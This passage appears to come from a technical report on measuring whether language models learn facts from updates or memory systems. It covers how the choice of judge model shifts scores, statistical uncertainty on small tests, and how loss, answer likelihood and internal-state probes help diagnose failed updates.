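The choice of judge can change which system scores higher. Spencer's original judge and the stricter second one agreed on 87.9% of the answers. After nine weeks of history, the first judge gave the best memory system 93.2% and a model that read the entire history 88.9%. The second judge reversed the order, giving them 80.2% and 84.0%.

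Small tests add uncertainty. After Song and colleagues' strongest update, the model recalled 35 of 48 codes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 83%. A score of 0 out of 48 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Yet *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Using loss to find out what went wrong

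A behavioural test can show that an update failed without showing why. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting loss and answer likelihood as well, but separately from the behaviour. Together they can help a developer find the step that failed:

| What the developer sees | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The loss on the original statement doesn't fall | The update is too weak or changes the wrong weights |
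| That loss falls, but the answer likelihood doesn't rise | The model has learned the sentence but can't use it to answer the question |
| The answer likelihood rises, but the model writes something else | A wrong answer is still more likely, perhaps from the first token |
| The model answers correctly but doesn't act on the fact | It doesn't see that the fact matters for the task, or the task is too hard |

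Loss is also useful for comparing two updates when the model recalls nothing after either. If one update raises the probability of the right code much more than the other, it may be better to develop further, although only a later test of the model's answers can confirm that.

Answer likelihood is more informative when a developer compares right answers with plausible wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. If the one right answer beats three of four wrong ones, the result is 0.75. This result depends on which wrong answers are in the comparison, but not on which answer the model writes. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the right code, "virex-188", ranked first among the candidates both before and after the update, but the model still wrote "1234567890".

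Token probabilities can also understate what a model has stored. By the same measure, Gekhman and colleagues found on average 40% more knowledge with a classifier that reads the models' internal states than with any score based on the models' outputs. They then used the classifier to choose the best of many sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. The gain was limited because the right answer to many questions was not among the samples.
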